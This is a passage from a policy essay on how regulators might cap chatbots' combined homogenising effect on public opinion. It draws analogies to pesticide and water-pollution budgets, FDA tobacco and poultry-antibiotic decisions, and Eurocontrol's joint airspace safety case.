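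Several pesticides can also share a single limit on total risk. EPA's *Cumulative Assessment of Risk from Pesticides* groups chemicals that cause the same toxic effect through essentially the same biochemical steps. The whole group then has to meet the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", according to EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk*.

The cup isn't divided into shares for each chemical. If a group fails the test, an EPA decision chart calls for reducing the risk from "any/all" of its members, so the agency has to choose which uses to cut. Such choices are contentious even for a single chemical. When the agency revoked the permitted residues of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, growers' associations demanded hearings to defend 11 uses that the agency had earlier identified as "high-benefit" (EPA, 2022).

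### A budget for lost variety

Suppose a country decides to tolerate a 5% loss in the variety of its opinions, measured by the effective number of views. In the imaginary population with ten equally popular views, that number could fall from 10 to 9.5. Following the water formula, a regulator might divide the loss like this:

5% = 2.5% for AI providers + 1.5% for other causes + 1% margin

If the regulator divided the 2.5% in proportion to exposure, the three providers from the earlier example, with exposures of 5, 3 and 2, would receive 1.25%, 0.75% and 0.5%.

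A budget deals with substitution better than attribution does. Under attribution, provider A could argue that it made no difference because its users would otherwise have gone to provider B. Under a budget, B's influence grows when A's users arrive, so B has to redesign its chatbot or turn people away to stay within its share.

Providers can together reduce variety by more than the sum of their separate reductions. Suppose a market has only two providers, and each is allowed to reduce variety by 1.25%, half of a tolerable total of 2.5%. Acting alone, either would raise support for the same view from 10% to 15%, taking support equally from the other nine views. That would reduce variety by 1.2%, so each provider is within its share. Together they raise support for the view to 20%, which reduces variety by 4.3% and exceeds the tolerable total. If they promoted different views, the loss would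 be 2.8%.

Water regulators avoid this problem by dividing up the pollutant rather than the damage. Kilograms add up, and regulators can use a model of the river to work out how many it can take. An AI regulator could likewise divide up the shift in opinion. A 5% loss corresponds to raising support for one view by about 11 percentage points, from 10% to 21%, so providers might share half of that, or 5.5 points. This assumes the worst case, in which all providers shift opinion towards the same view. The regulator could relax that assumption by borrowing from pesticide law and grouping models under the same limit only if they push opinion in the same direction. Since Jiang and colleagues found that rival models give similar answers, many of them might belong in the same group.

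The margin would probably have to be much larger than 1%. With a planned loss of 4% and 1% in reserve, the loss stays within the budget only if it is no more than a quarter above the estimate. But a chain of three uncertain links, like the one described for climate attribution, could make the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly seven. To allow for an error that large, the regulator could plan for a loss of only about 0.7% and would have to keep the rest as margin.

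### Who sets the limit, and in what units?

A state can base a water standard on whether people can fish or swim, and toxicologists can test how much of a pesticide harms an animal. Nobody knows of a comparable point at which a country has too little disagreement to function, so the 5% would be a political choice. Where no definite threshold exists, the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook recommends comparing the total with national or local goals, which officials, developers and the public should work out together. Managers of wilderness areas similarly set limits of acceptable change.

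Duinker and Greig distrust consultation as a way to find an ecosystem's limits, since a fish population will collapse at the same point whatever people agree on. But they think it might work well for social and cultural values, and variety of opinion is surely one of those. The greater danger is that a government, which has an interest in how much its citizens disagree, might set the limit to suit itself.

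The choice of index also matters. When support for one view rises from 10% to 21% and the others shrink equally, the effective number of views falls by 5%, which sounds small for a change that doubles one view's following. Another common index, 1 divided by the chance that two random people agree, falls by about 11.5%. A simple count of the views that anyone holds doesn't fall at all. The regulator would therefore have to fix the index in advance, as with the attribution rule.

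The regulator would also have to measure losses from a fixed year. If it allowed a 5% loss each year and reset the baseline annually, the country could lose 40% of its variety in a decade without anyone exceeding the limit.

A new company creates a further problem, because the existing providers' shares already add up to the full 2.5%. If a fourth provider arrives with an exposure of 2.5 and the regulator divides the total again by exposure, the newcomer gets 0.5% and A's share drops from 1.25% to 1%. A then has to change its product because a competitor has appeared. The regulator could instead reserve part of the total for newcomers. The federal water rules permit this by allowing shares for "existing or future" sources, but a reserve makes the limits tighter for existing providers from the start. Dividing by exposure also gives the largest allowance to whichever company already has the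 most influence.

An AI regulator might exempt small providers. The EPA's *Organophosphate Pesticides; Reassessment of Certain Non-Contributing Tolerances* (2002) did something similar, clearing 275 permitted residues because they added at most a negligible amount to the shared risk. But the regulator would need to judge small services as a group, because a thousand apps built on the same model might each look negligible but together have as much influence as one large provider.

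### How well the schemes have worked

The water limits have been much more effective on factories than on farms. States did little about them until environmental lawsuits forced them to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed state officials about a representative sample of 191 limits that had been in place for more than five years. The officials reported that 83% had met their targets for point sources, such as factories, but only 20% had met those for diffuse sources, such as farms. Factories need permits, whereas the federal law relies mainly on landowners to reduce pollution voluntarily. Pollution had fallen in many waters, but few had fully recovered.

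A budget for AI could fail in the same way. If providers kept to their 2.5% but other causes used 3% instead of 1.5%, the total loss would be 5.5%. Each provider could present a sound safety case while the country exceeded its limit. Nobody would want to require permits for newspapers or conversations between friends, so the regulator would have to reduce the providers' shares or accept the excess.

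*Dirty Water* (Brett, 2025), a more recent evaluation, is harsher. It examined 35,550 waters that states removed from their lists of impaired waters between 1997 and 2017. States removed about three-quarters of them simply because a load limit was in place, and recorded only two as having met the standard. Brett then checked water quality in a sample of 1,993 waters removed after getting a limit. She found that 59 (3%) had improved enough to meet the standard and continued to meet it. She estimates that less than 1% of all waters with limits have done so.

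Her measure is coarse, as she acknowledges, because it misses any improvement that falls short of the standard. The state data are also incomplete, and she has not yet compared these waters with similar ones that have no limit. Some limits have clearly helped, including the one for Chesapeake Bay, but calculating a limit is not enough to show that it protects anything.

Assessments of cumulative effects have a poor record too. The Council on Environmental Quality's handbook cites a study of 89 short environmental assessments that US agencies announced in 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

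In Canada, where cumulative effects assessments became compulsory in 1995, Duinker and Greig concluded that the usual practice did more harm than good, partly because it let people believe that someone was looking after the ecosystem. Developers wanted approval at the lowest cost, so consultants often just added a token chapter to a single-project report. The consultants rarely knew the ecological thresholds, and they sometimes couldn't obtain other developers' plans. AI providers would have similar trouble, because their rivals don't share usage data or plans for future models. Duinker and Greig drew on about two decades of experience in the field, not a formal review.

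Later writers have been hardly more positive. In *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) still found weak understanding and slow progress, although their verdict isn't independent because Duinker also co-wrote the earlier paper. Blakley's review of the international literature, *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, found that the method was still poorly understood in 2018.

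In 2020 the United States narrowed its requirements by repealing the 1978 definition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The new rules excluded effects that would happen anyway, and agencies were generally expected to ignore effects that were remote or came at the end of a long causal chain. Homogenisation could fall under any of these exceptions. The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored cumulative effects.

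The reversal lasted only three years. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the line did not have to assess the drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules the same year, and Caltrans, California's transport department, now warns readers of its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* that the federal rules no longer exist. A provider's share of an AI budget could disappear just as quickly after an election or a court ruling.

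### Work for public bodies

Duinker and Greig would prefer governments to assess whole regions and recover the cost from developers who use the results. Small projects would then avoid most of the burden. Smuha takes a similar position on AI, drawing on European environmental law, which treats a clean environment as an interest of society and can be enforced without an injured person suing.

She proposes public impact assessments, public monitoring and new procedural rights. A public authority that wanted to use an AI system in its decisions would first publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anyone with an interest could comment. She would consider extending this to private services that have become part of the public sphere, as a chatbot with 100 million users arguably has. An independent agency, modelled on the European Environment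 Agency, would track AI's effects on society over the long term. Members of the public could demand information about the systems that authorities use and comment on plans. They could also go to court if an authority ignored the rules, without having to show personal harm.

The right to go to court may matter most, because American states neglected their load limits until someone sued. It would also help with what Smuha calls the egocentrism problem, where people may agree to a practice because it benefits them, even though it harms others. For example, users who like their chatbot's answers have no reason to complain that everyone else is getting the same ones.

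Smuha recognises that the agency would struggle to find good measures, because the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking the rule of law down into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of countries. She cautions that the comparison with environmental harm may not always hold, and says she has not examined where the environmental mechanisms fall short.

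With such an agency, a provider could confine its safety case to its own service and rely on public figures for what it can't observe, such as its rivals' influence and the state of public opinion. The agency would have to be responsible for the total. If it set the limit too high or failed to notice that other causes had used up the margin, a provider could stay within its share and still contribute to an intolerable loss.

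## Has any single product been approved on a population-level argument?

A shared budget needs a public body to be responsible for the total, but two American regulatory regimes address population-level effects without a shared budget. A company that wants to sell a new nicotine product, or a new antibiotic for farm animals, has to argue about that product's effect on the whole population, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to accept the argument. Neither regime uses the term "safety case", but both require a single company to support a claim about a population with evidence.

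### Counting people who don't use the product

No tobacco product is safe, so the FDA can't require new ones to be safe. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, it has to decide whether allowing a product's sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". National Law Review's *FDA Issues First Marketing Authorization* explains that the agency must weigh the risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. The FDA can therefore approve a product that harms all its users if it replaces something worse, and can reject one much milder than cigarettes if it attracts too many people who would otherwise use nothing.

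Suppose smoking does a person 1 unit of harm over a lifetime and using nicotine pouches does 0.1. A new pouch persuades 10,000 smokers to switch, so each avoids 0.9 units. It also attracts 60,000 people who had never used nicotine, and each takes on 0.1:

(10,000 × 0.9) − (60,000 × 0.1) = 3,000

The population is better off by 3,000 units, even though six times as many people have taken up nicotine as have given up cigarettes. But if a tenth of the new users go on to smoke, each adds 0.9 units of harm, 5,400 in total, and the net gain becomes a net loss of 2,400. The net gain falls to zero when about 5.6% of the new users go on to smoke.

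The result also depends on what the smokers would have done without the pouch. If 3,000 of the 10,000 would have given up nicotine altogether, the pouch leaves each of them 0.1 units worse off instead of 0.9 units better off. The net gain is then zero, even if no new user ever smokes. But some of the new users might have become smokers if the pouch had not existed, and they count as a gain.

### What the companies file

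In January 2025 the FDA authorised 20 versions of ZYN, a nicotine pouch placed between gum and lip. They were the first nicotine pouches to pass the test, and the FDA's reasons correspond to the terms of the calculation. The pouches contain much smaller amounts of harmful substances than cigarettes and most smokeless tobacco, so the harm per user is lower. In the applicant's study, a "substantial proportion" of adults who smoked or used smokeless tobacco switched completely to ZYN. For young people, the agency relied on the 2024 National Youth Tobacco Survey, in which 1.8% of middle and high school students said they currently used nicotine pouches.

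The announcement doesn't give the proportion who switched or a net total, so outsiders can't check the balance from it. The youth figure is also limited because it covers every brand of pouch and doesn't show how many of these students would have smoked without pouches or how many will go on to smoke.

Applicants can combine such figures in a population simulation model. The modeller starts with a population of smokers, former smokers and people who have never smoked, then moves people between these groups each year at rates based on surveys and switching studies. Each group has its own risk of death. The modeller runs the simulation with the new product and again without it, and the difference in deaths is the product's estimated effect. The simulation makes the assumptions visible, but nobody has yet observed how many new users will go on to smoke, so the modeller has to guess.

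Surveillance after approval can reveal that a prediction was wrong. The FDA may suspend or withdraw its permission if, for example, many more young people start using the product. In June 2026 it also allowed ZYN's maker, Swedish Match, to advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases. The FDA (2026) concluded that consumers understood this claim and that it would benefit the population as a whole. The permission to advertise it expires after five years, and meanwhile the company has to study how users behave and what they understand about the risks.

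Juul's e-cigarettes were a harder case. They had been on sale since 2015 while the FDA held off enforcing the law, according to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025). The FDA authorised them in July 2025, three years after denying the company's application, according to *FDA Approves Juul E-Cigarettes For Marketing In United States* (Mealey's, 2025). *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes*, from the convenience store trade association NACS, quotes the government's reason, that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed any risks, including those to young people.

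Juul had filed more than 110 studies, and its chief executive said more than 2 million American adults had switched, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*. Senators replied, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Durbin (2025), that Juul had addicted millions of children, many of whom would never have picked up a cigarette. These claims could both be true, so the FDA had to judge what all these people would have done without Juul and how many teenagers the company would attract in future.

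The maker of Glas e-cigarettes relied on an age lock built into the product. The device works only after the user has proved their age with a government identity document and paired the device with a phone, and the app checks at random that the same person is still using it. The FDA (2026) authorised four Glas products in May after the company showed that most adults over 21 could unlock the device while younger people could not. In the worked example, a lock that kept out nine-tenths of the new users would reduce their number to 6,000. Even if a tenth of those 6,000 went on to smoke, the population would gain 7,860 units, provided that the lock did not deter the smokers. An effective lock makes the forecast of youth behaviour much less important, and the company can test the lock before launch.

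### Too lax or too slow

Critics on both sides object to the tobacco regime. After the June decision on ZYN's advertising, one health advocate called nicotine pouches a "profound risk" for young people, according to CBS News' *As FDA approves new marketing for nicotine pouches, some doctors sound alarms* (2026). A month earlier, the FDA had published guidelines that let companies launch certain products before it finished reviewing them. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some of the officials who enforce the rules learned of the change only the night before, and that the agency skipped the usual public comment period.

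Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the agency routinely misses its legal deadline because of a huge backlog. By January 2025 companies had applied to sell nearly 27 million products. Delay does harm under a population standard, because smokers who would have switched carry on smoking. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) said it intended to replace its 2021 rule on applications, citing a widespread illicit market and the pace of new products. The population standard will stay, because Congress wrote it into law.

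An AI regulator would also struggle to keep up. Providers change their chatbots every few months, so by the end of a five-year review like Juul's, nobody would still be using the model.

### Asking one company about resistance

Smoking harms individuals, and the FDA can add up the harm. Antibiotic resistance is more like homogenisation than smoking is, because the harm doesn't show in a single use. When a farmer treats a flock, the birds recover, but bacteria that can survive the drug multiply and reach people through food. Doctors may then find that a related drug no longer works. Many farms and several companies' products contribute to the same resistance.

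FDA's *Evaluating the Safety of Antimicrobial New Animal Drugs* (2026), known as GFI 152, nevertheless recommends that each company applying to sell such a drug assess the risk from its own product. The company gives three rankings:

- release: how likely the drug is to produce resistant bacteria in the animal
- exposure: how likely people are to take in such bacteria by eating food from that kind of animal
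- consequence: how important the drug's class is in human medicine.

The company ranks exposure by combining how much of the food people eat with how often it is contaminated. In the guidance's examples, chicken consumption ranks as high, at 67 pounds per American in 2019, and lamb consumption ranks as low, at less than a pound. A table then turns the three rankings into an overall risk. If the drug is one of the few treatments for a serious human infection, the overall risk is high even when release and exposure are both low. A company that lacks data on a factor affecting release should assume the worst about that factor.

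The guidance handles the boundary problem by defining what the assessments cover. The release assessment runs from when the animal receives the drug until slaughter, and the exposure assessment covers only food. Resistant bacteria also reach people through contact with animals and through the environment, but the FDA considers those routes later, when it sets conditions on the drug's use. The company doesn't have to calculate its share of the country's resistance. It can take the existing level from public surveillance and argue about what its own drug would add.

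The FDA uses rankings, which are crude, because the loss of a drug's effectiveness in people is difficult to measure. Every drug in the most important category ranks as high risk, so the overall ranking can't distinguish a dangerous use from a careful one. The agency has to judge that case by case, and may still approve a high-risk drug if, for example, only vets can prescribe it and farmers give it to individual animals rather than whole flocks. The FDA updated the guidance in August but has kept the same overall approach since 2003 (FDA, 2026).

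### How the FDA withdrew enrofloxacin

The FDA has also estimated the size of this kind of harm. Fluoroquinolones are antibiotics that doctors use for food poisoning and many other infections. The FDA approved one made by Abbott Laboratories for poultry in 1995, and another, Bayer's enrofloxacin, in 1996. Farmers gave the drugs in drinking water to every bird in a poultry house, sick or healthy, and a house often held more than 20,000 birds. *Antimicrobial Resistance among Campylobacter Strains, United States, 1997–2001* notes that nobody knew exactly how much farmers used, because neither they nor the manufacturers had to report it.

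Many chickens carry Campylobacter, a bacterium that rarely harms them but causes food poisoning in people. A few in every 100 million of these bacteria are resistant to fluoroquinolones by chance. The FDA's 2005 *Final Decision of the Commissioner* describes experiments in which treating chickens with these antibiotics killed the rest, and the resistant bacteria took over within a day or two and persisted until slaughter.

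The FDA knew of this danger before it approved the drugs. In 1994 the industry assured the agency that American farming methods made resistance unlikely, although scientists had reported it in other countries. The FDA restricted the drugs to veterinary prescription and helped set up a national programme, NARMS, that tests bacteria from people, animals and meat. By 1998, 13.6% of Campylobacter samples from patients were resistant. According to the FDA's *Enrofloxacin for Poultry; Opportunity For Hearing* (2000), doctors had prescribed fluoroquinolones since 1986, but resistance stayed very low until 1996 or 1997, soon after farmers began using them. The agency concluded that neither foreign travel nor patients' own treatment could explain the resistant infections that people were catching in the United States.

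When the FDA proposed to withdraw both companies' approvals, Abbott gave up its own and Bayer demanded a hearing. The agency's case included an estimate of how many people the drugs had harmed. In simplified form, the calculation was:

people harmed = infections × share from chicken × share of those resistant × share treated with a fluoroquinolone

The estimate for 1999 was that 9,261 people were ill for longer because their treatment worked less well, with a 95% interval of 5,227 to 15,326. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, a narrower range than the one for Chevron's share of heat damage. The estimate covered all fluoroquinolones used in chickens, and the FDA didn't need to divide the 9,261 people between Bayer and Abbott because it was removing both companies' products.

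Bayer wanted the agency to model every step from the farm to the meal, including how many bacteria a person has to swallow to fall ill. The commissioner replied that data on most of the steps were poor, so such a model would have required many more assumptions, and that the agency had no authority over slaughterhouses. The commissioner thought it better to start from the infections that surveillance had recorded and work backwards.

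The company also objected that the estimate that chicken causes about 57% of infections came from two studies of the early 1980s, and that newer research pointed to a lower figure. The FDA answered that a lower share would barely change the result. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 infections are resistant and were caught in the United States, and that nearly all of those 80 come from poultry. If chicken causes 570 of the 1,000 infections, about 80 of the 570 are resistant, or 14%. If it causes only 280, about 80 are still resistant, or 29%.

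The commissioner found the estimate reliable, but he didn't strictly need it. By law, the agency only had to raise serious questions about the drug's safety. Bayer then had to show that the drug was safe, and it could not. The order took effect on 12 September 2005, according to FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*.

Some of Bayer's staff had also disputed the science in print. In *Antimicrobial Resistance in Campylobacter*, a letter published the month before the commissioner's decision, Cox, Copeland and colleagues (2005) argued that nobody had identified poultry as an important source of resistance in people. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *FDA stops use of enrofloxacin for bacterial infections in poultry* (2005) says that farmers had given the drug to fewer than 1% of chickens, when serious disease threatened a flock, and that the few alternatives worked less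 well. The commissioner gave the drug's benefits no weight. For food from treated animals, the law requires a "reasonable certainty of no harm" to people, regardless of benefits, whereas the tobacco standard requires weighing benefits against harms.

A more troubling criticism is that the withdrawal came too late. Nearly five years passed between the proposal and the order, and resistance can persist after use of the drug stops. Price, Lackey and colleagues (2007), in *The Persistence of Fluoroquinolone-Resistant Campylobacter in Poultry Production*, tested supermarket chicken from two large producers that said they had stopped using fluoroquinolones in 2002. Spivey (2007), in *Resisting Arrest*, reports that bacteria from their chicken were still more likely to be resistant in 2004 and 2006 than bacteria from producers that used no antibiotics. If a chatbot narrowed the range of people's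 opinions and the effect persisted in the same way, the power to withdraw the chatbot would be much less useful than the power to stop it from launching.

### What AI providers would be missing

Both regimes depend on an agreed endpoint. Everyone agrees that lung cancer and a longer bout of food poisoning are bad, and regulators can weigh gains against losses under the tobacco standard because both concern health. A chatbot might give 10 million people better medical advice while reducing the variety of a country's opinions by 1%, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. The stricter rule for farm antibiotics avoids this comparison by requiring a reasonable certainty of no harm, but applying that requirement to variety of opinion might rule out every popular chatbot.

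Public surveillance matters just as much. The companies didn't run the youth survey or NARMS, so they could neither choose what was measured nor hide a bad result. The network that counted Campylobacter infections covered 37 million people by 2001. Nobody tracks the variety of opinion on that scale, and the best records of what people ask chatbots belong to the providers.

Even with such data, an AI regulator would find the cause harder to identify. Resistance is strong evidence that treated chickens were the source, because untreated chickens carry very little of it and scientists can match the strains found in meat to those found in patients. But an opinion that someone got from a chatbot looks the same as one they got from a newspaper.

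The FDA could also withdraw a product, and in the enrofloxacin case it removed both Bayer's drug and Abbott's rival product. If it had removed only Bayer's, farmers could have switched to Abbott's and produced the same resistance. An AI regulator would need similar power over every chatbot that pushed opinion in the same direction.

A provider could still borrow the method of GFI 152, which requires neither a share of the total nor a limit on it. Release would measure how similar the chatbot's answers are on disputed questions, exposure how many people ask it such questions, and consequence how much the subject matters, with elections ranked above recipes. Any factor with missing data would be rated high. Every large chatbot might come out as high risk, since Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across rival models, but a regulator could at least use the rankings to decide on which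 subjects to require more varied answers.

Approving a chatbot on this basis without independent monitoring would be risky. In the 1990s the FDA accepted the industry's assurances about resistance, which turned out to be wrong, but it had set up NARMS at about the same time and had evidence of the mistake within two years. A regulator that mistakenly accepted a provider's assurances about public opinion today might never find out.

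## Could one safety case cover all providers together?

The FDA judges one company's product at a time, even when several products cause the same harm. A regulator could instead ask for one safety case covering every chatbot in a country, so nobody would have to separate one provider's effect from another's. Aviation has a precedent. In January 2002, 41 states in and around Europe halved the vertical distance between aircraft at cruising height. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, wrote a single safety case for the whole airspace.

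### One safety case for 10,000 aircraft

Aircraft above about 29,000 feet used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because 1960s altimeters were not accurate enough at that height. The new rule cut the distance to 1,000 feet for aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which made room for six more flight levels. It affected 3,000 operators and about 10,000 aircraft, according to Eurocontrol's *European Programme for Implementation of Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* (2001).

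*The Generic Safety Argument* (Fowler, 2008) sets out the case in a form adapted for training. Its top-level claim is that the reduced separation is acceptably safe, meaning that the risk of an accident is within a fixed target, no higher than before and as low as reasonably practicable. Four arguments support the claim: the design is safe, states and airlines have followed it, the switchover will be safe, and checks will continue afterwards.

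The target allows 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from vertical errors. Altimeter and autopilot errors may account for half of that. If Europe has 8 million flights a year and each lasts two hours, the target permits one fatal accident every 12 or 13 years.

Nobody could test this by counting collisions, so Eurocontrol's analysts calculated the risk from events that happen more often:

collision risk = frequency of overhead passes × probability of being at the same height

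An overhead pass occurs when one aircraft flies directly above another that should be 1,000 feet below it. *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004) estimates the risk from equipment errors during these passes. Ground stations recorded how often aircraft came within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally, and analysts scaled that frequency down to the size of an average aircraft, getting about 0.0081 passes per flight hour. From measured height errors, they estimated a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ that two such aircraft were really at the same height. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹, less than an eightieth of the limit for equipment errors.

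The same reasoning determines what each airline has to do. The international specification limits the probability that two aircraft lose their 1,000 feet of separation to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and engineers worked back from that figure to an equipment standard for a single aircraft. *RVSM in Europe* (Parry, 2002) lists the main items, including two independent systems for measuring height and an autopilot that holds height to within 65 feet. An airline that meets the standard doesn't have to know which other aircraft are nearby. Chatbot providers don't yet have a requirement of this kind.

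### What the monitoring found

Before the change, Eurocontrol measured real aircraft with the ground stations and with portable units that staff carried on board. It aimed to cover 90% of flights, counted by combinations of operator and aircraft type, but fell short. The programme manager, Joe Sultana, admitted to Parry that Eurocontrol had decided to go ahead without monitoring enough aircraft. He also said airlines had pressed for an early start.

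By 2004, 100 of the 107 groups of aircraft met the height-keeping requirements. *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (Lewis, 2025) reports that the ground stations are still running and cost less than €1 per result.

Human error was the larger risk. When Izquierdo included pilots' and controllers' mistakes, the estimate rose to between 0.8 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, still within the target. Equipment accounted for less than 4% of this. Most of the rest was based on only 29 usable reports of aircraft at the wrong height, and some states had sent no information. Izquierdo called the airspace "tolerably safe" but said the data were too poor to be confident that it met the overall target. A notice to airlines, *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace*, warned that the estimated risk had increased because such errors kept growing.

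In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin calculated that Eurocontrol would need 10 to 20 years of flights to confirm statistically that it was meeting its target. He also objected that its hazard analysis considered only two aircraft at a time, although a collision-avoidance system that moves one aircraft away from another can bring it into conflict with a third.

His point about data is less serious for equipment, because analysts can measure overhead passes and height errors separately within months, provided the model combining them is right. It is a serious problem for human errors, which are rare and under-reported. The point about third aircraft would matter even more for AI, because the purpose of a joint case is to deal with several providers acting at once.

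A whole airspace can also fail a safety assessment. Moek and Smeltink (2005) assessed African airspace against the same overall target and found that the risk was too high.

### A contract for three providers

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) explains how to divide a safety case among several parties. Kelly was writing about aircraft computers whose programs can be swapped, and wanted engineers to avoid rewriting the whole case after every change. Each module of the case comes with a list of what it guarantees and what it relies on. To join two modules, an engineer checks that one guarantees what the other needs and that their evidence and assumptions are consistent, then records the match in a contract. If a company later changes its product, the other modules still hold as long as the new version keeps to the contract. This would suit chatbots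 because they change every few months.

Kelly warns that safe parts may not make a safe whole, so the case also needs modules about how the parts interact. The person or body that writes these modules is the integrator, a role that the BIG argument leaves open.

Suppose that everyone in a country uses at least one of three chatbots, from providers A, B and C. A regulator decides that together they may raise support for any one view on a disputed question by at most 11 percentage points. In the earlier example of ten equally popular views, a rise of that size reduced variety by about 5%. The contract might look like this:

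| Party | What it guarantees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider | Its chatbot raises its users' support for any one view by at most 8 points | The integrator's list of questions and test method are sound |
| Statistics office | It will give warning if more than a quarter of people use a second chatbot, or if conversations between people add more than a tenth to the shift | Providers and the public answer its surveys truthfully |
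| Integrator | The three chatbots together raise support for any one view by at most 11 points | The other parties keep their guarantees, and there has been no warning |

If each person used one chatbot, the average shift could be no more than 8 points. If a quarter of people use two and the effects add up, those people may move by 16 points, so the average could reach 10:

(0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 16) = 10

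Spillover, as users persuade their friends, adds another tenth and brings the total to 11.

The providers' sizes don't appear in this calculation. Every provider has the same limit per user, so the guarantee still covers someone who switches from A to B, and nobody has to divide a tolerable total of harm among the providers. Large and small airlines likewise have to meet the same height-keeping standard.

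But the integrator would need a further limit, on top of the combined guarantees, to prevent some losses of variety. If two views each gained 11 points and the other eight lost those points, variety would fall by about 12%, even though every provider might have kept to the contract.

No provider could responsibly sign such a contract today. The figures of 8 points, a quarter and a tenth are invented, and the short experiments done so far can't supply real ones.

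### How far the comparison holds

Bate and Kelly (2003) point out that a modular argument needs a system deliberately designed to have independent parts. Nobody designed the chatbot market this way. Providers train their models on similar data, and their users talk to one another.

Shared errors are also much less dangerous in aviation than in chatbots. Two aircraft that should be 1,000 feet apart vertically still are if both altimeters read 200 feet too high. But when two chatbots lean the same way, they make opinions more alike.

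Eurocontrol had trouble comparing the risk before and after its change, even though a collision is unmistakable and physics explains how height errors lead to one. Izquierdo reports that after two years nobody could clearly separate incidents related to the new rule from other incidents. A country that started measuring harm from chatbots now would have the same difficulty from the start, because chatbots are already in wide use.

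Airspace differs from AI in having a manager, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Eurocontrol did not own the aircraft, and it relied on states to approve them for the new rule. A year before the switchover, several states had no procedure for doing so. A joint case was possible only because governments gave one body the task of assembling it, and they could do the same for AI.

Airlines had a reason to take part because they expected shorter delays and lower fuel bills from the extra flight levels. AI providers would get no such benefit from a joint safety case, so a regulator would probably have to make participation a condition of operating in the country.

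### When one provider stays out

Europe excluded most non-compliant aircraft from these heights. About 2,000 aircraft, which made 8% of the flights there, had no suitable modification available and had to fly lower, go elsewhere or retire. Military and other government aircraft were exempt, but they made only about 1% of flights, and controllers kept them 2,000 feet from other traffic. The scheme still depended on wide participation. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol's council feared a shortage of approved aircraft could invalidate the safety case.

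A country could ban a chatbot whose provider refused to join, although it would struggle to stop people from running freely available models on their own computers. Otherwise the remaining providers would have to leave room for the outsider, as controllers do for military aircraft. Suppose C has a fifth of all chatbot accounts, stays out, and moves its users 30 points towards the view that A and B also favour. To keep the average at 8 points per account, A and B would have to lower their own limit from 8 to 2.5:

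(0.8 × 2.5) + (0.2 × 30) = 8

If C moved its users by 40 points, it would use up the whole allowance, and A and B could not influence opinion at all without exceeding it. A single uncooperative provider with a fifth of the market could therefore make the joint claim impossible to support.

### Who could be the integrator?

According to Eurocontrol's *EUR RMA Organization*, the unit that monitors European airspace is responsible for estimating the risk of collision, identifying individual aircraft with faulty altimeters and checking that operators have the approvals they need. A separate safety commission reviewed the original safety case, and Eurocontrol's council decided whether to proceed.

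AI would need a similar separation. A regulator can require providers to change their products, but it should not write a case it must then approve. An industry body would understand the products best, but its members would benefit from lenient limits. A statistics office has experience running surveys and protecting confidential data, though it would need to hire people who understand AI models. It is probably the best candidate for integrator, with the regulator setting and enforcing the limit.

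Keeping the industry out of the central role would also reduce the antitrust risk. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said there was no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They object only to collective restraint, not to a company choosing to slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

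The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not pooling evidence. But if rivals agreed on how far their chatbots could influence users, they would also be agreeing on what to sell, and a court might treat that as a restraint on competition. Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation is already legal. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters on specific plans. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law, while another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

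A modular contract avoids some of this risk because each provider deals with the integrator and never needs to see its rivals' data, and a regulator sets the limit. The providers would still need advice on whether they could meet to design the tests.

### Is this still a system-level case?

Eurocontrol's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) defines a system to include airspace, equipment, people and procedures. By that definition, all the chatbots in a country, their users and the rules that the integrator enforces could count as one system. Newspapers and schools would be outside the system, but the safety case would still have to account for them.

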